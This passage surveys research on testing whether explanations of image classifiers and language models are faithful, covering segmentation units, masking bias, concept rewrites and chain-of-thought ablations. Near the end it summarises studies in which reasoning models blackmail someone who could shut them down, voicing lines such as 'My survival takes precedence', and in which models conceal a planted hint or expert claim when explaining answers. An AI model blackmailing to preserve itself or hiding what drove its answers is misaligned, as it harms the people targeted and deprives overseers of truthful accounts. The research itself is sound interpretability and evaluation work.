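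LIME's linear model may also fit the classifier badly. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) treats its weights as an explanation only where it approximates the classifier's predictions.

### A network with hand-set weights

In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) set an image classifier's weights by hand, so they knew exactly what it computed, as we did with the loan formula. The network has 17 layers and about 675,000 weights. It counts the pixels of several colours and outputs the most common colour. The images contain coloured patches on a plain background, and every pixel in a patch affects the output equally.

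Designing the images and training a network on them would not have ensured that the network used every relevant object. In one such attempt, the network reached 100 per cent accuracy using only the objects near the edge of the image and ignored the object in the centre, which the design had also made relevant.

Zhang and colleagues scored each explanation on precision, the share of its total importance that falls on relevant pixels, and recall, how fully it covers those pixels. They combined the two into an F1 score between 0 and 1, with a main pass mark of 0.5 and a stricter one of 0.6. LIME's result depended on the segmentation algorithm. It failed at 0.5 with Felzenszwalb's algorithm, which joins similar neighbouring pixels into regions, and at 0.6 with Quickshift, which clusters pixels that are close in colour and position. It passed at both marks with Segment Anything, a neural network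 trained to outline objects.

The verdict clearly changed because of the unit, since the network and the explanation method stayed the same. But the design favours Segment Anything. Each patch is a separate object, and all its pixels matter equally, so LIME loses nothing by giving them one weight. Zhang and colleagues point out that a trained network might recognise a square by its corners alone. Segment Anything would probably outline the whole square, and LIME would then credit the middle as well as the corners.

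### Segmentation compared with the choice of method

In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) measured how much segmentation matters for trained networks. They treated an explanation method as a set of separate choices and tested more than 300 combinations of them on three image classifiers (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50), using 1,000 photographs.

For segmentation, they compared a 7 by 7 grid with SLIC, which groups pixels by colour and position into compact superpixels. They started SLIC from 49 centres, so the comparison mainly concerns the shape of the regions, not their number. They also compared ways of turning the classifier's scores into importance values. Besides the averages that RISE uses, they tried prediction difference analysis (PDA), which measures the average fall in the score when a region is hidden, and SHAP, which fits a linear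 model as LIME does but weights the copies differently.

Each result's score is its insertion score minus its deletion score, so higher is better. In the per-pixel versions, a pixel near a border takes part of its importance from the neighbouring regions.

| Calculation | Grid, per region | SLIC, per region | Grid, per pixel | SLIC, per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDA | 14.9% | 17.1% | 16.5% | 17.6% |
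| LIME | 15.0% | 17.4% | 16.8% | 18.2% |
| SHAP | 14.6% | 17.5% | 16.7% | 18.3% |
| RISE | 15.8% | 18.0% | 17.8% | 18.8% |

When each region gets one value, switching from the grid to SLIC adds 2.2 to 2.9 points, while the best and worst calculations on the same segmentation differ by at most 1.2. The choice of segmentation therefore matters about twice as much as the choice of calculation. When each pixel gets its own value, the two choices matter about equally, since switching to SLIC adds 1.0 to 1.6 points and the best and worst calculations differ by 1.2 or 1.3.

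The number of altered copies had a larger effect than either. LIME's average score was 6.8 per cent with 50 random copies and 24.1 per cent with 400. With 49 regions, the linear model has 50 numbers to estimate, and 50 copies are barely enough to determine them. A finer segmentation has more weights to estimate and so needs more copies. If a study uses the same number of copies for every segmentation, low scores for small units may reflect too few copies rather than the size of the units.

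### Identification codes on scanned documents

SLIC and Quickshift suit photographs because objects often differ in colour from their surroundings, but nearly everything on a scanned page is black or white. Telnoff and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 320,000 scanned documents in 16 categories and used LIME to explain its decisions on invoices, budgets and forms, which it often confused. They compared superpixels with grids and with the boxes that text-recognition software draws around pieces of text.

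| Regions | Agreement between repeated runs | Fit of the linear model (R²) | Insertion (high is good) | Deletion (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| Text boxes and one background region | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
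| Text boxes and a 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

Text boxes had the best insertion and deletion scores. SLIC scored much better than Quickshift on insertion and slightly worse on deletion, but the difference in average deletion scores was far smaller than the variation between documents. With SLIC, the linear model explained only about 22 per cent of the variation in the classifier's scores, so its weights summarised the classifier poorly.

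The choice of regions also affected whether LIME exposed a shortcut. Many documents in this collection carry identification codes that are typical of their category. Telnoff and colleagues cite earlier work in which classifiers lost accuracy when researchers obscured these codes. In 15 of 60 sampled documents, LIME with text boxes ranked the code as the most important region. LIME with SLIC put the code among its top five regions in only 5 of those 15. In the other 10, the code's average rank was about 39, and in one case it was 71st.

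Someone who saw only the SLIC explanations of those 10 documents would probably have missed the shortcut. Telnoff and colleagues attribute this to superpixels that merged the code with the surrounding background. In another of their examples, SLIC split the code across several superpixels, but the explanation still gave it noticeable weight because the classifier relied on it heavily. The same algorithm can produce superpixels that are too large for one document and too small for another.

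The comparison is one-sided because it uses the 15 documents on which text boxes did best, so it doesn't show how often SLIC ranked a code first when text boxes did not. Covering only the code in each document and rerunning the classifier would test more directly whether the classifier needed it.

### Whether the scores share a scale

The insertion scores of 0.764 for text boxes and 0.080 for Quickshift probably don't come from equivalent tests, because text boxes leave the rest of the page unassigned to any region. When Telnoff and colleagues added a single region for everything outside the boxes, the insertion score fell from 0.764 to 0.179 and the deletion score rose from 0.031 to 0.359, although the boxes had not changed. This is probably because a test using only text boxes never masks the paper around them, so the classifier always receives an ordinary page with some text missing. When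 the background is also a region, the insertion test starts from an entirely black image, as it does for Quickshift.

The number of regions alone can also change the deletion score. For example, a classifier might output 1 until the tester has blacked out any 10 per cent of the image, and 0 from then on. Every ranking of regions is then equally good. With 10 equal regions, the output is 0 after the first step, so the deletion score is 0. With 100 equal regions, the output stays at 1 for nine steps, so the deletion score is 9/100, or 0.09. The coarser division gets a better score although its explanation is no better, and the difference is larger than the one between Quickshift and SLIC.

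Pihlgren and Främling avoided this problem by hiding the same number of pixels at each step, however the image was segmented. They still doubt that such scores can be used to compare different kinds of map, because people read a map of large regions differently from one that marks edges and textures.

A deletion test that removes the same amount of an image at each step can be too coarse when the evidence is very small. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* (2026) concerns images so large that the relevant part may occupy less than 0.01 per cent of the area. The first step could remove all of that part, and the test would then not distinguish an explanation that ranks it first from one that ranks it slightly lower. The paper therefore uses steps that start very small and grow.

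*Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026) found that insertion ranked explanation methods differently from deletion and tended to give higher scores to broader maps. It uses insertion only as a supplementary check. If a comparison of units relies on only one of these scores, a unit may therefore appear more faithful just because its regions are larger.

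### When masking makes the image look strange

Every test so far assumes that masking a region removes the information in it and does nothing else. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, found that this assumption often fails. As they blacked out more square patches in photographs, a ResNet-50's predictions shifted towards unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". With random patches masked, it classified a photograph of a flatworm as a "crossword puzzle". The classifier seemed to be responding to the pattern of black squares.

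They call this effect missingness bias. It changed the classifier's answers even when they masked the least relevant patches first. By the time they had masked a quarter of the image, the answers were largely unrelated to what was still visible.

Masking causes problems for LIME at two stages, because LIME builds its explanations from masked images and researchers then use masked images to test them. Jain and colleagues ran LIME on the ResNet with eight masking colours and compared the regions it ranked highest. Explanations made with different colours agreed barely more than random ones would. The researchers then masked the top-ranked regions of four explanations: the ResNet's own, one from a second ResNet, one from a different type of network, and a random one. Masking changed the ResNet's answers at about the same rate in all four cases. A large effect from masking the top-ranked regions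 is therefore weak evidence for an explanation of this network.

Jain and colleagues repeated the masking experiment with superpixels and with patches from 14 to 56 pixels wide. The bias appeared in every case, though it was weaker for very large patches. They also masked the people in photographs and checked whether the classifier still recognised the other objects. The ResNet's predictions for those objects were less stable than those of a vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and processes each as a token. Since the bias varies with patch size, a verdict that differs between small and large units may reflect how strange the masked images look rather than which parts the classifier uses.

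A vision transformer can skip the tokens for removed patches, so the tester doesn't have to fill the gaps. Jain and colleagues found that this greatly reduced the bias, and that the transformer's own LIME explanation then did better than the other three. Training a ResNet on partly masked images also helped, but the retrained network is not the one people wanted to explain.

AttributionLab measures how much unfamiliar inputs can distort rankings of explanation methods. Zhang and colleagues built a second version of their hand-set network that responds unpredictably to colours outside its design, much as a trained network may respond to unfamiliar inputs. They ranked explanation methods by three tests that alter the image, then calculated how closely each ranking correlated with the one based on the known relevant pixels, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.

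| Test | Correlation when unfamiliar colours cause erratic output | Correlation when they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity-N | 0.65 | 0.81 |

Insertion's ranking had almost no relation to the truth with the erratic responses and agreed only moderately without them, so strange images are not its only weakness. Changing the replacement value could also reverse a verdict, even when the unit stayed the same. Integrated gradients, another explanation method, compares an image with a reference image that is supposed to contain no information. It passed at 0.5 when the reference was the true background colour, a very dark grey, but failed when the reference was pure black.

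The problem persists in recent medical classifiers. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a brain scan that a vision transformer correctly labels "tumor". Blacking out irrelevant patches changed the label to "healthy", even though the tumour was still visible. The patches were replaced with black squares rather than skipped as tokens, so a vision transformer is still vulnerable when the tester masks the image in the usual way.

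Their remedy adjusts the network's outputs without changing the network itself. If z is now the network's list of class scores, the corrected list is Wz + b. They choose W and b so that the corrected answer for a masked image matches the network's answer for the original. On brain scans, the correction improved the sufficiency of LIME and SHAP explanations.

This improvement is hard to interpret. Sufficiency improves when a network keeps its answer on masked images, and the correction is designed to make it do so whichever parts are masked. Some of those images are missing the tumour as well as irrelevant tissue, so the correction may hide some real losses of evidence along with the bias. The resulting explanation also describes the corrected system, not the original network.

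### Removing whole objects

Another way to avoid black patches is inpainting, in which an image-editing model removes an object and fills the gap with plausible background. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (Wen, Madinei and Eckstein, 2026) used inpainting to test vision-language models, which take in images and produce text. A language model listed the objects in each of 307 scenes, a newer version of Segment Anything outlined them, and an image generator removed them one at a time. This produced 1,306 edited images, and human reviewers checked that the objects were gone.

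Wen and colleagues asked 19 models to describe each scene five times with an object present and five times with it removed by inpainting. They scored the object's importance as 1 minus the average similarity between the two sets of descriptions, and ran the same test with 227 people. The models picked the same most important object as people did in 57 to 65 per cent of scenes, while two groups of people agreed in 73 per cent. Wen and colleagues report that flaws in the inpainting do not explain this gap.

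Their study also compares pixel-based explanations with the effect of removing objects. For one model, Qwen3-VL-4B, they made three kinds of heat map from its internal attention and gradients, and scored each object by the highest value inside its outline. With all three kinds, objects tended to score higher when removing them had less effect. The average rank correlations between score and effect were −0.34, −0.30 and −0.24, whereas random scores would have averaged about zero.

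Part of this disagreement between the two units may come from how pixel values are converted to object scores. Each object is scored by its highest pixel value, which could come from a single bright speck. For maps from a separate model that predicts eye-catching objects, Wen and colleagues found that using the average instead lowered the correlation with people's rankings from 0.378 to 0.258. They do not report the same comparison for Qwen's heat maps, so it isn't clear how much this choice contributes to the negative correlations.

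Deciding what counts as an object also takes judgement. Wen and colleagues merged nearby objects with the same label, so candles arranged in a heart became one unit. They left out sky, sea, walls and anything covering more than 30 per cent of the image, because removing such large areas tends to make the image generator invent a different scene. Their test therefore could not detect whether a model relied on the sea to recognise a boat.

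An object also affects pixels outside its outline. *GeoRemover* (2025) notes that traditional inpainting changes only the masked area, so it can erase a person and leave their shadow. *BeyondMasks* (2026) scores object removal in video twice, once for the object and once for the shadows, reflections and movements it caused. If a classifier can still detect the person from the shadow, removing the person's pixels will understate the person's importance.

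Ordinary context can have the same effect. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) removes single objects from photographs and checks whether a model still reports them. If it does, the surroundings were enough to produce the answer, and the photograph is unsuitable for testing how the model locates the object. Wen and colleagues describe a scene in which removing a fishing rod changed people's descriptions from fishing equipment to rubbish, while models could often infer the rod from what was left. The small measured effect correctly describes what happens when the rod's pixels are removed from that scene, but it does not show that the models made no use of the rod in the original image.

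### Editing an image until the answer changes

With counterfactual images, the tester doesn't have to list any units. An algorithm makes small, realistic edits to a photograph until the classifier's output changes, and the explanation is the difference between the original and edited images. If the output changes from "smiling" to "not smiling" when the mouth closes, the classifier appears to have relied on the mouth.

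Realistic edits can still mislead, because a classifier's output sometimes changes in response to tiny differences that have no wider significance. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, checked for this by training a second network to imitate the classifier. If an edit changes the classifier's output but not the second network's, they count it as exploiting a quirk. They used photographs of faces, adding a small copyright tag so that it correlated with smiling.

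On a ResNet-18, an earlier method called DiME changed the answer in 88.5 per cent of attempts, but only 12.4 per cent of those changes also worked on the second network. For SCE, the paper's own method, 100 per cent did. On a vision transformer, the corresponding shares were 15.6 per cent for DiME and 63.9 per cent for SCE. SCE has an advantage on this check because it searches for edits using a smoothed imitation of the network, and the check uses another imitation.

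In a second test, which doesn't depend on that check, Bender and colleagues simulated a user who knew the correct answers and used the edited images to retrain the classifier. On photographs without the artificial correlation, retraining cut the ResNet's errors by 69.6 per cent with SCE and by 3.0 per cent with DiME. SCE's edits were evidently better at exposing a fault in the classifier.

As with highlighted words, whether an edit counts as faithful depends on the claim it is used to support. An edit that exploits a quirk accurately shows one change that would alter this network's answer, but it becomes unfaithful when someone reads it as a claim about smiles or copyright tags in general.

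### When each size of unit misleads

Pixels are a poor choice when the evidence lies in a pattern that remains when any single pixel is removed. Pixel maps also vary a great deal for reasons unrelated to the image. In *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made maps from the gradient of the score at each pixel and found that maps from two separately trained networks looked quite different. Averaging the values within each superpixel made the maps much more alike.

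That agreement is a reason to use superpixels only if the differences were noise. Gong and colleagues prove that averaging within groups can never move a network's map further from the ideal map that unlimited training data would give, provided both maps are averaged. The proof holds for any grouping of the pixels, including a bad one. If two networks rely on different pixels, averaging will hide the difference, and Gong and colleagues accept that someone debugging one network may want to see it. The results on scanned documents fit this pattern, since the 4 by 4 grid, which ignores page layout, gave the most consistent explanations.

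Testing with large regions gives misleading results when the evidence is smaller than the region, as with the identification codes. The error is easy to overlook because the explanation looks stable and may score well. A tester who suspects it can divide the highest-ranked regions further and run the test again, which takes less computation than using small units everywhere.

Objects are suitable units for questions about objects, but a classifier may be using something else. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, cite classifiers that failed to recognise a cow on a beach and reported a herd of sheep in an empty green landscape. A faithful heat map for such a classifier would mark the background, like the road in the photograph labelled "car". To avoid this problem, Arras and colleagues ask a network questions about particular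 objects in computer-generated scenes with a plain background. They then check how much of a heat map's importance falls on the relevant objects, without altering the image. The method still assumes that the trained network uses those objects. Perfect accuracy doesn't guarantee this, as the network in AttributionLab that ignored the central object shows.

Testers can also report results for several units separately. *READ* (2026), which explains the decisions of video classifiers, ranks whole frames, patches within each frame, and all patches from all frames together, and gives each ranking its own insertion and deletion scores. Unlike a single combined score, these separate scores may show that an explanation is good at finding the right moment in a video but bad at finding the right place in the picture.

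## Do verdicts on stated reasons change between words, sentences and concepts?

When a language model recommends a job applicant "because of her experience", that reason doesn't correspond to one specific part of the input. A tester could change the word "experienced", the sentence that contains it, or every detail that bears on her work history. No study appears to have tested the same stated reasons first with single words and then with whole concepts. The closest comparison comes from work on written reasoning, where researchers reached different conclusions about which sentences mattered when they required a sentence's content to be absent from the rest of the reasoning, not just from one place.

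Whether the model gives its reasons before or after its answer also matters. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) distinguishes explanatory faithfulness, which is whether an explanation reflects how the model decided, from causal faithfulness, which is whether the answer depends on the written reasoning. Explanatory faithfulness applies to any explanation, including a chain of thought, where the model writes its reasoning first. Causal faithfulness applies only to a chain of thought. The word and concept tests below address explanatory faithfulness, and most of the sentence and step tests address causal faithfulness.

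### Inserting a word

The counterfactual test, which Pepa Atanasova and colleagues introduced in 2023, inserts one word into the input. The version now in common use adds a random adjective before a noun or a random adverb before a verb. If the model's answer changes and its new explanation does not mention the inserted word, the explanation counts as unfaithful.

In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) describe a test in which Qwen2.5-72B had to judge whether a man is outdoors, based on a text about an older man sweeping the ground while someone else enters a building. The model assigned a probability of 99.8 per cent to "neutral", meaning that the text does not settle the matter. After the researchers changed "the building" to "the greyish building", it assigned 93.8 per cent to "entailment", meaning that the man must be outdoors. Its explanation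 was that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, and it did not mention "greyish".

A model can get a perfect score on this test by repeating the whole input in every explanation. The correlational version prevents that by checking whether explanations mention influential words more often than other words. For insertion i, let Iᵢ be the size of the change in the model's answer probabilities, and let Eᵢ be 1 if the explanation mentions the word and 0 if not. The score is

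CCT = Σ(Iᵢ − Ī)(Eᵢ − Ē) / √(Σ(Iᵢ − Ī)² · Σ(Eᵢ − Ē)²)

where Ī and Ē are averages over all insertions. Repeating the input earns nothing, because the explanation then mentions every word whether or not it had an effect.

Siegel and colleagues ran these tests on 75 models with 500 million to 72 billion weights, using 20,000 insertions on each of three sets of common-sense and inference questions. Within each model family, larger models were more faithful, and every score rose with accuracy on the task. They caution that on these tasks, the reason a person would find plausible usually also leads to the right answer. A model trained to give plausible reasons could therefore score well even if its explanations contained no information about its own decision.

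The correlation also depends on how often the insertions change the answer. On one of the three sets, only 1.4 per cent of insertions changed Qwen2.5-72B's answer. Suppose a model's explanations mention 60 per cent of the words that change its answer and 10 per cent of the words that don't. If we record each effect as "changed" or "unchanged", the correlation is 0.52 when half the insertions change the answer but only 0.19 when 1.4 per cent do. Larger edits would probably change answers more often, so a model with the same mention rates could get a higher correlation from a concept test than from a word test.

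Siegel and colleagues propose a score called F-AUROC to remove this dependence. They ask for explanations of different lengths and compare the share of influential words that the explanations mention with the share of uninfluential words they mention. The score runs from 0.5 to 1, and it doesn't fall just because answers rarely change.

Word tests also miss some mentions. Siegel and colleagues check whether the explanation contains the inserted word or another form of it, so if the word is "elderly" and the explanation cites "advanced age", they record no mention. They record a mention even when the explanation calls the word irrelevant.

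### Changing a concept throughout a question

How much changing a single word affects a model's answer depends on the task. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own answer would change. With film reviews, swapping a few words such as "dull" and "gripping" was often enough. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the models often had to alter people, actions or relations.

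Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) change concepts in *Walk the Talk?*. In their opening example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It chose the woman 74 per cent of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders, it chose the woman, now the 54-year-old, 70 per cent of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender. The swap had to change "man", "woman" and the pronouns together, because changing only one word would have left a woman referred to as "he".

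The full method uses GPT-4o to list the concepts in a question and rewrite the question with one concept changed or removed. For each concept, Matton and colleagues calculate two numbers:

- The causal effect is the average divergence between the model's answers to the original question and its answers to the rewritten versions. It is zero if the answers stay the same.
- The explanation-implied effect is the share of the model's explanations that present the concept as an influence, averaged over the original and rewritten questions.

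A question's faithfulness score is the correlation between these two numbers across its concepts. Most questions have only a few concepts, so Matton and colleagues estimate the scores with a statistical model that pools information across questions. They used 30 questions from BBQ, which tests for social bias, and 30 from MedQA, which comes from medical licensing exams. They collected 50 responses per question. The language models they tested date from 2024 or earlier.

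| Model | BBQ (90% interval) | MedQA (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The least capable model scores highest on both sets, whereas faithfulness rose with ability in the word tests. This reversal may not be due to the intervention unit, because the two studies also used different questions, models and scores, and the intervals here overlap heavily.

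In one BBQ question, removing a concept and replacing it revealed different hidden influences. The question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asks which of them is incompetent. GPT-4o nearly always answered that this was undetermined. Its explanations always cited the men's tasks, which had a causal effect of 0.03, and never their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. When the question left out their wealth, GPT-4o often picked the man who was asking for help. Matton and colleagues conclude that the mention of wealth had triggered its safety training. When the men's wealth was swapped instead, GPT-3.5 was more than twice as likely to pick the man asking for help if the question described him as rich.

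Rewriting a whole concept can change other things. Matton and colleagues compare each question directly with its rewrite, so any accidental change counts towards the concept's effect. RATE's double rewriting is meant to solve this problem. Matton and colleagues report that GPT-4o sometimes made mistakes. They also assume that each concept can change while the others stay fixed, and acknowledge that their method sometimes fails when concepts are correlated. For example, if an application gives both a profession and a salary, removing the salary may have little effect because the profession still suggests it. Changing several concepts together could help, but they leave that for later work.

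Concept tests can find influences that can't be traced to any single word. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) applies them to hiring, university admissions and loan approval, including 2,500 loan applications. It reports a concept as a hidden bias if changing it has a statistically significant effect on decisions and the model rarely mentions it in the cases where the decision changed. Siegel and colleagues describe a study of this kind in which the formality of the writing, among other things, influenced eight models.

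### One explanation under both tests

An explanation can pass the word test and fail the concept test. Suppose a model reads a loan application from a retired teacher who was born in 1955, graduated in 1977, has a two-year repayment record and wants to buy a car. The model puts the probability of approval at 40 per cent. Its explanation always cites the repayment record and never cites age. But any one sign of old age lowers the probability by 50 percentage points, and further signs make no difference.

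| Change to the application | Approval afterwards | Size of change | Does the explanation cite it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insert "elderly" before "teacher" | 40% | 0 | No |
| Insert "patchy" before "repayment record" | 10% | 30 | Yes |
| Insert "red" before "car" | 40% | 0 | No |
| Make every detail fit a 35-year-old | 90% | 50 | No |
| Lengthen the repayment record to ten years | 70% | 30 | Yes |
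| Replace the car with a motorcycle | 40% | 0 | No |

The correlation between effect and mention is 1 over the three word insertions and 0.11 over the three concept changes. Inserting "elderly" has no effect because the application already shows the applicant's age in three places, just as either sentence about the job made the other redundant in the earlier loan example. Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that word tests miss such reasons.

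The opposite can also happen. Suppose the application had contained no sign of age, so that inserting "elderly" did lower the probability, and the explanation had cited "advanced age". The explanation would fail the word test because "advanced age" doesn't match "elderly", but the concept test would count it as a mention of age.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, applied several tests to explanations whose faithfulness they already knew. They edited two copies of a model so that both would give the same answer for different reasons. For example, they edited one copy to represent Rihanna as a researcher and the other to represent her as a lawyer, so both should answer no when asked whether she is a singer. For each copy, the explanation that cites its own edit is faithful and the one that cites the other copy's edit is not, so a good test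 should score the faithful one higher.

A comparison of seven tests on Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B found that all seven often did no better than chance, so passing any one of them is weak evidence of faithfulness. One test inserted a word into the input, while others cut the reasoning short, added a mistake to it, paraphrased it or replaced it with dots. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the unit, because the tests differ in many other ways, and its result assumes that the attempt to alter the models' beliefs worked. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) reports that training a model to do better on one test that edits the reasoning does not always improve its results on the others.

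Verdicts can also change when the intervention stays the same, because they depend on how one judges whether an explanation mentions the reason. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, compared three automatic methods for judging whether a chain of thought acknowledges a hint added to the question. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that the three methods, applied to the same 10,276 cases, gave faithfulness rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For hints that play on a model's tendency to agree with the user, one method counted 883 cases as faithful that another counted as unfaithful, while the reverse happened in only 2 cases. One model ranked first under one method and seventh under the other.

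### Removing a sentence of reasoning

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used the sentence as the unit for chains of thought, because single tokens are not coherent steps and a paragraph may combine several steps. They studied 20 solutions to hard maths problems, averaging 144 sentences each, by a 14-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1.

They measured each sentence's importance in two ways. In the first, they interrupted the model just before and just after the sentence, demanded an answer 100 times at each point, and compared the answers. In the second, they returned to the point before the sentence and let the model write the rest of the solution again, 100 times. They kept the versions in which the new sentence T had a different meaning from the original sentence S, and calculated

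importance(S) = D_KL[ p(answer | T replaces S) ‖ p(answer | S stays) ]

where D_KL is the divergence between two sets of probabilities. Interrupting the model made calculations look most important. Rewriting favoured sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work. Bogdan and colleagues suggest that a plan often determines the calculations that follow, so a calculation may change the immediate answer without changing where the solution was heading. Both methods used the same sentences, so the difference comes from what happens after the sentence.

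A model may also restate a sentence's content later, so Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) compared two kinds of removal in *Thought Branches*. The first removes a sentence from one place, as before. The second counts only continuations where nothing similar appears later, which makes the unit the content wherever it occurs. They applied both to four reasoning models in a fictional scenario where the model blackmails someone who could shut it down.

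When sentences were removed from only one place, all types of sentence seemed about equally important. When their content was also kept from reappearing, sentences that planned the blackmail stood out as important, while statements about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence", had almost no effect, though a reader might have taken them for the motive. The result for plans is not very surprising, since a continuation without a plan for blackmail is unlikely to end in blackmail.

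Repetition also affects tests that count necessary steps, because when a solution states a result twice, the result remains if either sentence is deleted. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) acknowledges that its test, which removes single steps, would make such reasoning look decorative even if the model had used it. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) divides solutions at blank lines and before words that signal a new step. On one set of maths problems, one model's solutions averaged 22 steps and another's averaged 70, so "half the steps are unnecessary" could mean different things for the two models.

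Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, removed reasoning steps cumulatively, looking for a small set that still led to the right answer. They first discarded steps that stated the answer and everything after the point where the reasoning was sufficient. The final sets contained 18 to 31 per cent of the remaining steps when the order of removal was based on the model's gradients, and 31 to 43 per cent when another language model chose the order by reading the text. Even a random order produced smaller sets than the other model's order in all ten comparisons, although the random search considered more removals. The text alone was evidently a poor guide to which steps the model could do without.

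Some influences are spread across many sentences. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and selected 40 chains of thought that led to that answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied longer and longer portions of each chain into a prompt without the hint. The model usually became gradually more likely to give the wrong answer as the portions grew. A test that removes one sentence at a time could therefore show little effect from any single sentence.

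The effect of an intervention also depends on where the replacement sentence comes from. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concerns. Sentences written by people or copied from other chains of thought had little effect on the outcome, while sentences with similar meaning that the model itself generated at that point had much larger effects. A small effect from an inserted sentence may therefore only mean that the sentence did not fit its context.

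### Editing steps whose consequences are known

When researchers edit reasoning written in ordinary prose, it is often unclear how the answer should change. Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (*Breaking the Chain*, 2026) avoid this problem by using tasks in which a fixed rule determines the answer from the intermediate steps. To grade a chemistry answer, for example, a model marks each item on a list as true or false and then adds up the points. If the researchers change one mark, they know what the new total should be.

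Somov and colleagues first check whether the model's answer y agrees with its own intermediate structure m under the rule C, that is, whether y = C(m). They then edit m to m* and check whether the new answer y* equals C(m*). The table gives the proportion of cases that pass the first check and the proportion that pass both, for the two largest of their 12 models.

| What they edited | Llama 3.1 70B: first check | Both checks | Qwen3 235B: first check | Both checks |
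|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks on a grading list | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Answers to fact-checking questions | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| A query about a table | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| A step in running a program | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.74 | 0.16 |

Qwen's answers usually agreed with its own account of how a program ran, but they rarely followed an edited account. Somov and colleagues suggest that a stronger model can work out the result directly from the program, which remains in the prompt. The grading task depends more on the list, so Qwen's answers there followed the edits more often.

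A model can fail without ignoring its steps. It may have followed the edited steps but made an arithmetic mistake. When Somov and colleagues let the models pass the steps to an external tool that applied the rule, most of the gap disappeared. A model may also notice that an edited step contradicts the program and correct it. Its answer may then have depended on the original step even though it did not follow the edited one.

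### Looking for the stated reason inside the model

A test that changes only text cannot show whether the model computed the concept its explanation names. In *NeuroFaith*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026) also object that when inserting a word changes the answer, the model may be basing its new answer on some other part of the text. They instead look for the named concept in the model's activations.

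Bhan and colleagues' main example is a question with two steps, such as which country the director of the film *Persona* came from. To answer "Sweden" by reasoning, the model has to identify Ingmar Bergman first. They take the intermediate name from the model's explanation and search for it in the model's activations by having the model describe them in words. The explanation counts as faithful if the name turns up in at least one activation they search. In one case, a model answered correctly and named Morris Halle in its explanation, but its activations pointed to Noam Chomsky.

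Among correct answers, the share of explanations that were faithful rose with model size in the Gemma 2 family, from 48.4 per cent at 2 billion parameters to 60.8 per cent at 9 billion and 68.8 per cent at 27 billion. These models answered only 7 to 22 per cent of the questions correctly, so the figures cover a small share of cases. Finding a name in an activation also doesn't prove that the model used it. For classification tasks, Bhan and colleagues manipulate the concept's activations and observe the output, which is closer to the ablations in earlier sections.

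Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, use SAE features as units, which assumes that such features are stable enough for the purpose. They run a model twice on each question, once answering directly and once after a chain of thought, and find the features that are active at the answer in both runs. They then ablate these shared features in the direct run and measure

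Δp = P(answer) − P(answer after ablation)

A large fall counts as evidence that the chain of thought draws on the same features that support the direct answer. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen unshared features had almost no effect, even when the researchers matched the size of the change. But the amount of overlap between the two runs barely predicted the fall. High overlap made a large effect only 8 per cent more likely than usual.

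This internal test can also give a different verdict from reading the text. Wang and colleagues found that features with a large effect on the answer did not always correspond to anything in the written reasoning. A chain of thought can therefore score well on Δp while leaving out a reason that mattered. They tested only questions on which the model gave the same answer with and without reasoning, so the results do not cover cases where the reasoning changed the answer.

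### Planting a known cause

In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) first introduces a cause himself by adding a sentence to each multiple-choice question saying that an expert has concluded that a particular wrong answer is right. Over 2,116 questions, this made three models 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to give that answer. When he asked the models why they had chosen it, they rarely credited the expert. One of the four models he tested did so 6.4 per cent of the time, and the other three did so at most 1.8 per cent of the time.

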